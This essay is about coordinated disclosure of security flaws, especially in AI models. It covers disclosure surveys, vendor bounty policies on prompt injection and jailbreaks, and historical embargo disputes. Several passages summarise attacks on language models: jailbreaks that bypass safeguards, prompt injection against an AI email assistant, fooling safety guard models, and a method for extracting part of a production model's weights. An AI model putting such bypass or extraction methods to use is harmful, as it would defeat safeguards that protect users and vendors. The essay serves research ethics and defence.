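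Tramèr and colleagues gave notice so that others could verify their claims, and they mention no period for repairs. They published the code for all their attacks. They notified the inventors of the defences rather than any companies that might be using them, so their practice is compatible with what Spring and colleagues described. Notifying the inventors was still worthwhile, because a team that says someone else's method fails could have tested it wrongly, and the inventors are well placed to notice the mistake.

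The best argument for publishing such attacks at once is that a company may otherwise adopt a defence that doesn't work. The best reason to give notice first is that a method may already be in use without the attacker knowing. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to detect models specialised in producing child sexual abuse material without generating any. The team expected that organisations might start using it, in partnership with the child-safety group Thorn, when the paper came out. The team therefore asks researchers to report weaknesses privately and to publish only after all current users have the patch.

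That request has no end date, so one slow user could delay publication indefinitely. But it shows why an attacker should ask a defence's authors whether anyone relies on it. If nobody does, the attacker can publish once the authors have had a chance to check the result. If a product uses the defence, the flaw is much more like a bug in that product.

### How often papers report telling anyone

Disclosure is a familiar subject in security research. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) examined 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Most of the papers, particularly the technical ones, did not discuss ethics. Technical papers that did discuss it focused mostly on reporting flaws to the affected parties.

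Lent and colleagues found a very different custom among researchers who study language technology security. They collected 80 peer-reviewed papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, by searching for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". Sixty dated from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. The team read the sections of each paper where authors normally discuss ethics, then searched the text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". None of the 80 papers reported that its authors had told a vendor before publication, and 41 didn't discuss ethics.

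The lack of clear disclosure statements in the papers Lent and colleagues sampled is weaker evidence that researchers failed to notify vendors than it appears. Some of the papers propose defences, and their authors may have had no flaw to report. Many of the others describe attacks on models the researchers had trained themselves, or on old ones such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Some authors may also have written to a vendor without mentioning it in the paper. But even the papers that tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, had no clear disclosure statement, and their authors did have a vendor to notify.

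The sample is probably representative of the field's main venues. Lent and colleagues separately estimated that these venues had published about 200 security papers, including 70 of the 80 in the sample. They also cite a good example from outside the sample, in which researchers extracted part of a commercial model, told OpenAI, and published after the company had responded and mitigated the risk.

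A more recent paper, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026), examined 54 papers published between 2023 and 2026 on AI agents built to break into computer systems. In nine of them, the researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards to make it carry out the attack, and none of the nine mentions telling the model's provider. In the only paper where researchers had found a new software vulnerability, they did report it to the vendor.

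Happe and Cito suspect that researchers in this area see a bypass as a by-product of building the agent, and so don't think of it as something to report. The reasoning in *ADVERSA* may also apply, since the earliest papers in the collection already described ways of suppressing refusals. Happe and Cito coded only what the papers stated, and they stress that a missing statement isn't proof of misconduct. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so the count is a baseline for judging those rules rather than evidence that they have failed.

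Happe and Cito write that all four leading security conferences ask for coordinated disclosure in their 2026 calls if a paper reports a vulnerability. They want the calls to cover bypassed safeguards explicitly. That would settle the status of the nine papers, but it would also require researchers to report bypasses that the provider has seen many times.

### How much notice to give

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before any publication and to say in the paper that they did so. For a preprint, this means 60 to 90 days before the paper goes online. Under the 2026 calendar, an author who waited until the IEEE S&P rebuttal deadline to contact them would give slightly less than 60 days' notice.

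The advice gives vendors more time than the 30-day windows that Project Zero and Anthropic plan, and far too much time for a bug in a hosted service that the vendor can fix in a week. For a weakness that requires retraining a model, even 90 days may be too short. Lent and colleagues acknowledge that the vendor may only be able to warn users about the risk in that case. The vendor can still use the notice period to prepare the warning.

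They also point out that notification doesn't scale well. Reviewers often want experiments on many models, and each extra model may mean another company to contact. A script can test a jailbreak on 20 models overnight, but researchers have to correspond with the security teams themselves.

### What vendors accept

A duty to notify is easier to follow if the vendor wants the report. Piao and colleagues searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They checked the standard files where websites list security contacts, bug-bounty platforms and web search results, and found documents for 168 vendors. The other 96, or 36% of the total, had no public way to report a flaw.

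Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The team divided the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 units and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then coded the rest.

The table shows how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of these flaws.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
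|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors that address AI flaws nearly always accept those that break an ordinary security rule, such as who may see which data. They also tend to accept model extraction, which threatens their own intellectual property. But few of the 264 vendors accept flaws specific to models. Prompt injection, the most widely accepted of these, was in scope for only ten vendors (about 4%), and jailbreaks were in scope for three (about 1%).

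These figures probably understate what vendors would act on. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as silent because they had a channel but hadn't updated their policies for AI. One of them, the maker of Cursor, had still patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Eight other vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid no reward. A vendor may therefore want to hear about a flaw that its bounty programme excludes. The study covers policies up to August 2025, when many vendors were still revising theirs.

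Vendors that exclude jailbreaks tend to dispute the first two premises. Google's policy described a jailbreak as affecting only "a user's own session", which implies that it exposes nobody else. That is reasonable if the user merely gets a rude answer, but less convincing if the model writes a fraudulent email, because the victim is outside the session. Google also said that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, and OpenAI argued that model problems don't suit a bounty because it can't fix them directly. These are good reasons not to pay for every example, but a vendor can still use a report to reduce a risk that it can't remove.

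### When the venue demands notice and the vendor won't take it

A conference's rules may require an author to notify a vendor about a flaw that the vendor's policy excludes. The author can still comply, because the IEEE S&P rule requires disclosure and doesn't require the vendor to agree that the flaw is a vulnerability. The practical difficulty is finding someone who will read the report.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes reporting one jailbreak to three companies. OpenAI replied within days. Google didn't reply to two reports sent through Gemini's feedback function. Rivasseau got no meaningful response from Anthropic's user-safety address, although an Anthropic researcher contacted directly promised to pass the details on. Piao and colleagues had classed Google and Anthropic among the nine most supportive vendors,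 and OpenAI among those that kept AI problems out of their main programme. One researcher's experience can't show which company handles reports best, but it suggests that a welcoming policy helps little if the report goes to the wrong address.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know about the existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a different form for each company, because vendors rarely seem to pass reports on to competitors.

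Only two of the 12 forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, included a question about whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to soon. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues they needed this to decide which reports to handle first. An author with a paper deadline should therefore put the expected publication date in the report, even if the form has no question about it. Developers also wanted to know the exact model and version, and whether the researcher had reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

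If the vendor has no suitable channel, the author can turn to a coordinator. The CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE forms cover any company's systems. Longpre and colleagues built a free tool that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that if a vendor doesn't respond to a report of a conventional vulnerability, the researcher can get a CVE number from an independent issuer and publish without the vendor's cooperation. Rivasseau points out that jailbreaks don't receive CVE numbers, so this option is less help with them.

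Researchers in China have fewer options. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* describes rules in force since September 2021 that forbid them to publish details of a vulnerability before a fix is available, or to share them with any overseas organisation other than the vendor. They couldn't send the details to CERT/CC if a vendor ignored their report. If the rules also cover flaws in models, which isn't certain, a researcher might never be allowed to publish details of a flaw that the vendor can't fix.

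In other cases, the author's next step depends on the vendor's answer. If the vendor calls the flaw out of scope and plans no change, the main reason for a delay is gone, and the author can reasonably publish on the original date. It is harder to know what to make of no reply. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports an attack on five guards, which are models that check text for harmful content. The team told all five vendors in October 2026 and released the paper the same month, before any had responded. The vendors may have been ignoring the report or may not have read it yet.

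When a vendor doesn't respond, a fixed disclosure period that starts with the first report works better than waiting for a reply. Rivasseau's paper appeared in September 2026, more than three months after the last formal report to each company, which is longer than Project Zero's 90 days. The author can then tell reviewers who received the report, when, through which channel and how they responded. Reviewers can fairly ask for that record, but they shouldn't require the vendor to acknowledge the report, because a vendor could then block a paper by not answering.

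## When a vendor asks for a talk or paper to be delayed

A vendor that wants more time than the researcher plans to give can ask for a later date. It can also ask the researcher to leave out details, drop the product's name, or withdraw the talk or paper.

These requests affect the public in different ways. If a researcher postpones a talk, users stay uninformed for longer but eventually get the full account. If the researcher speaks on time but leaves out the working details, users learn of the risk and attackers still have to work those details out. Leaving out the product's name probably helps the vendor more than its users, because users can't tell whether the flaw affects them, while an attacker can try the leading products. A withdrawal has no end date, so it can keep a flaw secret permanently.

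A researcher does not have to accept an embargo. But a vendor can also go to the venue or the researcher's employer, and either may cancel the talk against the speaker's wishes. The vendor can also threaten to sue, or ask a court for an injunction forbidding publication. Four disputes from before the current generation of AI products show what vendors gained by these means.

### Cisco and the talk its speaker gave anyway

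Michael Lynn worked for the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS). He planned to show at Black Hat in July 2005 how an attacker could take full control of Cisco's routers, which carried most internet traffic. In an interview quoted in Schneier's *More Lynn/Cisco Information*, Lynn said that Cisco became nervous when it saw the talk in the conference listing.

Cisco then persuaded ISS to cancel the talk. According to *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, Cisco employees tore Lynn's paper out of every printed copy of the proceedings. ISS told Lynn to speak on another subject in the same slot. Lynn resigned and gave the original talk on 27 July.

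Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat the same day for copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets, eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005) reported. The parties settled a day later. AP's *Cisco, Security Researcher Settle Dispute* (2005) says Lynn agreed never to repeat the information and to return any Cisco source code. Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) called the legal action a "last resort" and said the company objected to how Lynn and Black Hat had handled the flaw, not to the fact that someone had found one.

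Black Hat's founder gave the other side that November in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (Moss, 2005). He wrote that Lynn had shown how to exploit a known flaw rather than revealing a new one, and that ISS's own marketing reviewers had passed the presentation three times. Before the event, Black Hat had tried to accommodate the requests to remove material. Afterwards it had to hand over its copies of the talk and wipe them. Moss still refused to change how Black Hat chose speakers, since an organiser can't stop someone on stage from departing from the printed version.

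Moss also credited the talk with getting thousands of routers patched. Black Hat was a defendant, and Moss gives no evidence that customers wouldn't have patched their routers without the talk. But if patches already existed, as his claim implies, Cisco didn't need a delay to write them. At most, a delay would have given customers more time to install them, and many may not have known they needed to hurry.

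### The Boston transit authority's ten-day order

Three MIT students, Zack Anderson, R.J. Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, found ways to ride the Boston subway for free and planned to present them at DEF CON in August 2008. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) said it learned of the talk on 30 July. *Federal Judge in DefCon Case Equates Speech with Hacking* (Zetter, 2008) reports that on 31 July the MBTA told the students' professor, Ronald Rivest, that the FBI was investigating. Anderson said this was not "a very pleasing way to start a nice dialogue".

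The two sides met on 5 August. According to court records summarised by the Digital Media Law Project, the students refused to hand over their presentation but agreed to write a three-page summary of the flaws. They also removed a reference to "free subway rides for life" from the description of the talk. The MBTA sued on 8 August under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against breaking into computers. AP's *Court blocks subway hack showing* (2008) reported the MBTA's complaint that the students had offered to teach others the attacks before it had a chance to fix the flaws. The students denied withholding information about the flaws.

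A judge barred the students for ten days from disclosing anything that would help people defraud the transit system. DEF CON was already under way, so the order made the talk impossible, as *Injunction lifted against MIT students* (Edge, 2008) pointed out. In their *Reply to Opposition to Motion for Reconsideration of Temporary Restraining Order* (2008), the students' lawyers called the order a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. The MBTA wanted to extend the order by five months, about as long as it expected the repairs to take. Judge George O'Toole refused on 19 August, finding that the MBTA was unlikely to win under the computer-fraud law, according to BetaNews' *Gag order against 'subway hackers' lifted* (2008).

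The agency therefore stopped the talk even though it lost the argument. But The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the MBTA's request for the order, filed in open court, contained enough detail for someone to repeat the attack. By December the parties had settled and the students were helping the agency, according to news headlines listed on *MBTA v. Anderson*, a page by one of the defendants.

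### Volkswagen and one sentence

Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham found a weakness in Megamos Crypto, a chip-based system that checks wirelessly that a driver has the right key before the car will start. They told the chip's manufacturer in 2012 but told Volkswagen only in May 2013, according to Bitdefender. The USENIX Security Symposium had accepted their paper for that August. Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to block publication, arguing that it would help thieves steal millions of cars.

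On 25 June the court granted an interim injunction, pending trial. Communications of the ACM reported that the judge acknowledged the value of academic free speech but said there was "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The researchers had taken the algorithm from software available online since 2009, so criminals could have done the same, but this didn't help the researchers' case. *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), a post on a motor-law blog, explains that the judge thought the seller of the software knew it could facilitate crime. The judge expected Volkswagen or its fellow claimant, Thales, to win at trial.

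The court would have allowed a version without the sensitive parts, but the authors withdrew the paper. The University of Birmingham said it was "disappointed" but would respect the court's decision, according to Satter (2013), in *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack*. Verdult still spoke at the symposium. He was to cover background, related work and alternative systems instead of the technical core, according to the abstract of Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*. The authors also posted a cryptographic hash of the finished paper, a string calculated from the file that would change if the text did. They could later use it to prove what they had written in 2013.

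The paper came out in August 2015, after the researchers and Volkswagen agreed to remove one sentence. That sentence described one component of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). USENIX put the paper in a supplement to the 2013 proceedings and gave the authors an evening session, as King and Henderson announced in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair* (2015). Verdult and Garcia presented it on 12 August, 778 days after the injunction.

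If Volkswagen had asked for the removal of that one sentence in 2013, the paper might have appeared on time. But the company may have accepted so small a cut only because two years had passed. Critics objected to the ruling on principle. Schneier (2013), in *Scientists Banned from Revealing Details of Car-Security Hack*, wrote that security won't improve unless researchers can publish, and noted that a similar lawsuit over the Mifare chip had failed in 2008. CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* called the ruling a blow to academic freedom and progress in vehicle security.

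### Intel's repeated embargoes

Intel asked for its delays and got them. On 12 September 2018, the VUSec group at VU Amsterdam told the company about RIDL, a class of processor flaws that let one program read another's data. The group sent more attack code on 29 September, and IEEE S&P accepted the group's paper in December. Intel coordinated the disclosure and planned it for 14 May 2019, 244 days after the first report.

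*MDS*, VUSec's web page on the flaws, gives a dated account of what followed. Intel first showed the researchers its full technical description on 10 May. They tested Intel's updates that day and found that some of the flaws they had reported could still be exploited. On 13 May, one day before disclosure, Intel asked for a new embargo until 12 November on everything its own document didn't cover. The researchers agreed, to protect users. They withheld their test programs and removed several details from the paper, including any comment on the flawed fix, as the *RIDL addendum* explains. They presented the shortened paper on 20 May.

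In July, Intel told the group that it had overlooked the attack code from September, although it had paid a bounty for the submission. By November, Intel had asked for a third embargo, which covered two related variants and ran until 27 January 2020. One of the flaws held back in May had also become public by November, 409 days after the researchers sent Intel a working attack. That was more than four times Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

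An Intel spokesperson said that its updates "greatly reduce" the risk, according to Android Central's *Intel's major chip flaw still hasn't been fixed*. Jerry Bryant of Intel, quoted in TechBeacon's *ZombieLoad is back*, described the November advisories as part of a regular monthly schedule that helped customers decide which updates to install first. VUSec complained that Intel fixed each demonstrated variant without addressing the underlying cause, and that long embargoes removed the pressure to do better.

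Under the May embargo, customers who installed the updates had reason to think they were safe, and the researchers who knew otherwise had agreed not to tell them. Another team had also reported the main withheld flaw to Intel in April, so two teams had already found it independently. But publishing everything on 14 May would have given attackers a method that Intel took at least six months to block. The researchers' decision to comply was reasonable given what they knew that day, but they had little time to consider it.

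| Dispute | What the vendor wanted | How it applied pressure | What happened at the event | When the details came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2005 | No talk on the routers | Speaker's employer, then a lawsuit | Lynn resigned and spoke | At the talk |
| Boston transit authority, 2008 | No details until a repair | Students' professor, then a court order | No talk by the students | In the agency's court filing |
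| Volkswagen, 2013 | Key sections removed | Injunction | A talk without the technical core | August 2015, minus one sentence |
| Intel, 2019 | Some findings held for six months | Request to the researchers | A paper with details removed | November 2019 and January 2020 |

Only Volkswagen and Intel kept the details secret for long. Intel did so without going to court, which was easier because the researchers also wanted to protect users.

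### OpenAI asks for one number to stay out

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) agreed to a much smaller request over *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They showed that outsiders could calculate part of a commercial language model from its answers. The last step in such a model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a longer list of scores, one for each word or word fragment that could come next. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent directions. Someone who collects more than *h* lists can count the directions and learn *h*, which indicates roughly how large the model is.

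With more work, the team recovered the matrix itself, up to a mathematical transformation. This cost under $20 in total for two older OpenAI models. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding *h* cost about $200, and the team estimated that recovering the whole matrix would cost about $2,000.

OpenAI asked the team not to publish *h* for the GPT-3.5 Turbo models, and they agreed. The paper says they "decided to withhold" it in discussions with the company, and doesn't present the request as an order. They did publish *h* for three older models, which OpenAI had retired. They also chose not to extract the full matrix from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and deleted the data from the attacks they did carry out.

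OpenAI had some leverage, because it had given permission for the experiments in advance and checked the results, and one of the 14 authors worked there. But readers lost little from the omission, since the paper explains the method in full. Users and other vendors don't need the number to understand the weakness. It mainly matters to competitors who want to know how OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI and Google had also changed their services before publication, which made the attack harder or more expensive. Without those changes, any reader could have used the method to find the number for a few hundred dollars, so withholding it would have achieved very little.

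Neither side's account mentions a disagreement over the date. A long extension would have been risky in any case. Carlini (2024) reports in *Why I attack* that another team independently found the same weakness and published it a week later.

### Glaze and the case for not waiting

Artists use Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, to make small changes to their pictures before posting them. The changes are meant to stop image generators from learning an artist's style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They trained a generator on 18 protected images by each of ten artists, then asked people recruited online to compare its pictures with those of a generator trained on unprotected art. Simple, widely available image processing got around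 all three tools.

Carlini, one of the researchers, writes that the team gave the Glaze group a draft before publishing so that it could check for errors, but saw no point in waiting for a patch. An artist can't change the protection on a picture that someone has already downloaded. A forger could save it, wait for an attack on the protection and then train a model on the picture. Each day of delay would have led more artists to post work under a protection the researchers knew was broken.

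In its reply, the Glaze team thanked the researchers for disclosing the attack responsibly and did not mention any request for a delay. It said it would release version 2.1, with added resistance to the attack, the same day. It disagreed with what it took to be the paper's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It argued that spam filters and antivirus programs are useful without being perfect, and that artists can update the tool and treat their pictures again.

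The exchange became more personal on a public chat server with 15,000 members, where Ben Zhao, whose group makes Glaze, posted messages about Carlini. Carlini responds to the messages in his essay. He understood them as an accusation that he didn't care about improving security.

Carlini has the better argument about timing for pictures already online, because treating a picture again doesn't help if a forger has kept the old copy. The Glaze team had itself warned on its website that a future technique might expose art already protected. For new pictures, waiting a few days for version 2.1 would have given artists something to switch to when they heard the news. But Hönig and colleagues had found earlier updates of Glaze and Mist no more effective, so they had little reason to expect much from another one.

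The Glaze team also had to rebuild the attack from the paper's description to begin testing its repair. The researchers later shared their code, which produced better images than the team's version, so the first tests had used a weaker attack than the real one. A vendor that receives working code with the first report may need less extra time.

### Why more AI disputes may not be public

Neither of these cases was a dispute over a date. Few accounts of AI vendors asking for a delay have become public, but such requests may not be rare. Vendors and researchers usually negotiate in private, and an embargo may discourage them from discussing the negotiations. When a request succeeds, the only sign of it in the paper may be a sentence saying that the authors followed responsible disclosure. If a speaker withdraws a proposal before the organisers announce the programme, the public never learns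 that a talk was planned.

The older disputes became known because three of the vendors went to court and VUSec published its correspondence dates. Nvidia's request for a seven-month embargo on GPUHammer is public because the researchers disclosed it. They partly declined the request by releasing the paper a month early.

Some disagreements about AI flaws may also stay inside companies. Nine of the model-stealing paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the attack also affected a Google model. An employee who disagrees with an employer's decision about timing can appeal to a manager or resign as Lynn did, and most would presumably appeal. Hosted products also reduce the need for requests, because a vendor that can repair a chatbot in four days has no reason to ask for a four-month delay.

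### When a delay is worth granting

Carlini judges requests for a delay mainly by whether the vendor can repair the flaw in a way that protects people. A delay can give the vendor time to make that repair, but if no such repair is possible, it only adds to the number of people who rely on something broken. As a student at Berkeley, Carlini found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that would have let an attacker drop other students from their courses. He kept quiet for four years. The university had nobody who could repair the system quickly, and students had to use it, so a public warning wouldn't have helped them.

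That example is a strong argument for granting some delays, but only when users can't protect themselves. A company that learns of an unrepaired flaw in its AI email assistant can switch off the assistant or restrict what it can read, which it can't choose to do if the flaw is kept secret. A researcher can partly address this problem by warning users that a risk exists and withholding only the method.

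Vendors can also argue that a talk can be given later, while a published attack can't be taken back. The information can still be published after a delay, but the speakers may lose their slot. The MIT students won in court ten days after the judge's order and never got their slot at DEF CON. Attackers may also harm people during the delay, and that can't be undone either. The argument is strongest when the vendor asks for days or weeks and is already testing a fix.

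The chance that someone else will find the flaw is a reason to refuse a delay, and in both the Intel and model-stealing cases someone else did. But the other finders also reported or published it openly, and no attacker is known to have used it first. Publication gives the method to every attacker at once, whereas rediscovery may give it to only a few people, some of them honest. The risk of rediscovery is therefore more often a reason to shorten a delay than to refuse one. A vendor that receives a second report of the same flaw should tell the first researcher, because the second report changes the case for waiting. In the Intel case, VUSec found out about some of the other teams only shortly before disclosure.

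Researchers who refuse a delay often want to warn people who build similar products. Carlini and a colleague found weaknesses in over half of the popular Chrome browser extensions they examined. They let the developers fix the flaws first, then published because other developers were likely to make the same mistakes. The same reasoning applies to prompt injection, which affects many vendors' assistants. If researchers give one vendor six months, its competitors may spend that time building the same weakness into their products. A general description may be enough to warn them, so this is a better reason to publish a description than to publish a working attack.

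Schneier's point about academic freedom is strongest against court orders and legal threats. A researcher who chooses to wait can still decide to publish. But a vendor that is granted one delay may get used to asking for more. VUSec agreed to an extension the day before disclosure and then received another request. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking the vendor to explain what work remains, name an exact date, and accept that the researchers will publish on that date even if the fix is late.

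### Compromises that keep the slot

Suppose the vendor of the email assistant writes on 2 December, a week before a Black Hat talk in London, that its fix won't be ready until mid-January. The speaker could cancel the talk, but has several other options.

The simplest option is to give the talk without the working details. The speaker could explain why the assistant follows instructions in a stranger's message and show a recording of the result, but leave out the message itself. The speaker needs to be careful, because an experienced listener may be able to work out the message, as the earlier discussion of abstracts suggests. Verdult's 2013 talk avoided this problem by omitting the technical core entirely, so the audience learned less.

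The speaker can then publish the rest on a fixed date. VUSec did this with two addenda to its paper, and the GPUHammer team planned to do it with its code. A hash like the one Verdult and colleagues posted gives attackers no useful information, but it lets researchers prove later that they already had the full result. That proof can matter if another team publishes during the delay.

A later slot is harder to get. Black Hat appears to have added OpenAI's talk on the Hugging Face break-in after its ordinary call had closed, and USENIX gave Verdult and Garcia an evening session two years late. Both were exceptions for work that had attracted wide attention, and an ordinary speaker who gives up a place can't count on the same treatment. Researchers submitting papers have more options, since USENIX can embargo some papers until the symposium and the IEEE S&P chairs can allow longer windows in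 exceptional situations.

Whatever the vendor and speaker agree to, they should record in writing which details will be left out. VUSec had one day to work out which parts of a finished paper fell under Intel's "blanket embargo". A request that lists the sentences, figures or files it covers is easier to check, and is harder for the vendor to extend to findings it merely dislikes.

### When the law imposes the delay

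Researchers in China may not publish details of a vulnerability before a fix is available, and those who live and work there are unlikely to escape this rule by giving the talk abroad. A vendor anywhere in the world can therefore gain more time from such a researcher by being slow to release a fix, without asking for a delay or giving a reason.

The accompanying ban on sharing details overseas may apply even earlier, at submission, because applicants must describe the flaw to Black Hat's organisers, and academic venues send whole papers to reviewers in several countries. A submission could therefore break the rules even if the vendor fixes the flaw long before the event. Showing a draft to a co-author at a foreign university might raise the same problem.

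The cautious course is to apply to a conference only after the vendor has fixed and announced the flaw, although organisers prefer new material. For Black Hat's London event, the fix would have had to be public by 22 July.

The rules conflict most with Carlini's reasoning when a vendor can't fix the flaw. Carlini would then publish quickly, while a researcher in China might never be allowed to publish. The researcher could still report the flaw to the vendor, which could warn its users.

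## Whether an event date is a good deadline

A vendor that asks for a delay can fairly object that the conference date is unrelated to how long its repair will take. But such a date has advantages over one that the researcher and the vendor negotiate, partly because it is arbitrary.

### The case for a date set by someone else

A vendor can plan for an event. DEF CON announced the dates of its August 2027 conference almost two years ahead, so any company that expects to be the subject of a talk there can keep engineers free that week.

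An event date is also hard to negotiate. A researcher who chose the publication date can easily move it by two weeks, and the vendor can then ask for another two, much as Intel did with VUSec. A researcher with a conference slot would have to give it up to grant a delay, so the vendor has less reason to expect one and is more likely to start work.

A vendor that can't move an event's date can still ask the speaker to cut material. The date also isn't a certain deadline until the organisers accept the talk. Applicants to Black Hat's London event might not have heard whether they were accepted until 25 September, so a vendor that learned of a flaw in July could have waited in the hope that the organisers would reject the talk.

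### What economists found about deadlines

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which a body such as CERT/CC, acting for the public, sets a protected period during which it keeps a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release its patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only part of the losses that customers suffer from a delay, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. The public body can correct this by shortening the protected period. In the model, a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

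The best deadline in such a model depends on the flaw, so a conference date would match it only by chance. A date many months away also puts little pressure on the vendor at first.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publishing a flaw makes vendors release patches sooner. Using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, they estimated that publication made a vendor with no patch yet nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing its patch on a particular day would have a chance of almost 2.5% once the flaw was public.

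That result concerns publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to work beforehand, through the threat of publication. Project Zero's high rate of fixes within 90 days is more relevant, but it has no comparison group.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses data that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues released, covering flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than privately disclosed ones. The post suggests this is because people tend to report the most severe flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% in an updated version.

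The published output for the 35% figure doesn't support that conclusion. The post uses a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient means they arrive sooner. The coefficient for private disclosure is positive on average, which would give private reports a 35% higher patch rate. The effect also reverses over time. For a flaw of average severity, the fitted patch rate under private disclosure was about 2.8 times the public rate in 2001 but about 0.7 times in 2003. The model fits poorly, as the post acknowledges, and is weak evidence in either direction.

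The 2010 result is therefore the best available evidence that publication speeds up repairs, but it comes from conventional software from more than 20 years ago. A company that can repair its own chatbot in four days may need less pressure to act.

### What the organisers can't take into account

Organisers of an August conference choose its date without knowing which flaws speakers will present. One speaker may describe a jailbreak that produces offensive poems, and another may describe a way to read any customer's email. Both vendors have to be ready the same week, although the first may need an afternoon to fix the flaw and the second may need to retrain a model.

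CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* bases its disclosure timeline partly on whether users already have a way to reduce the risk. If they don't, CISA considers how long the vendor needs to fix the flaw. This timeline suits the flaw better than an event date, but it gives the vendor some influence over disclosure that an event date would not.

Conferences also make many flaws public at once. With over 100 Briefings in two days at Black Hat and DEF CON straight afterwards, a company's security staff may have to read about, test and patch several products in the same week. Academic submission deadlines can similarly bunch private reports if authors write to vendors when they finish their drafts. A fixed window that starts with each report spreads publication over the year, provided the reports themselves are spread out. (The bunching has one benefit, which is that many of the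 people who need to hear about the flaws are in Las Vegas that week.)

The most serious objection is that organisers prefer new material, which rewards researchers for holding findings back. A researcher who finds a flaw in February can tell the vendor at once and save only the public account for an August talk. But the vendor may then fix and announce the flaw, which makes the talk less new. Researchers are therefore tempted to delay the private report as well, which is much more dangerous for users.

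### How the risk of rediscovery grows

A simple model shows why. Suppose that other people find the flaw at a constant average rate, and that *m* is the average number of days until the first of them does. Each extra day then reduces the chance that the flaw is still undiscovered by the same proportion. After *T* days, the chance that someone else has found it is

P(*T*) = 1 − exp(−*T*/*m*).

The table applies this formula to a flaw that stays unfixed throughout. It includes two common disclosure windows and two waits from the first cycle of USENIX Security 2027: 142 days from submission to the final version, and 351 days from submission to the end of an embargo.

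| Wait | *m* = 2,521 days | *m* = 730 days | *m* = 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 90 days | 4% | 12% | 39% |
| 142 days | 5% | 18% | 55% |
| 351 days | 13% | 38% | 86% |

The values of 730 and 180 days are only illustrations. The figure of 2,521 days comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report by the research institute RAND. The report uses data on more than 200 exploits, or working attacks, that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, an exploit and the flaw behind it lasted 6.9 years before becoming publicly known.

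Ablon and Bogart also measured overlap more directly, by checking what share of the collection other people had found and disclosed within a given interval. The median was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals, well below what the formula gives for *m* = 2,521. They suggest that people who develop attacks privately may look for different flaws and use different methods than researchers who intend to publish. If so, their figures understate the risk for a researcher whose rivals use the same methods on the same chatbot.

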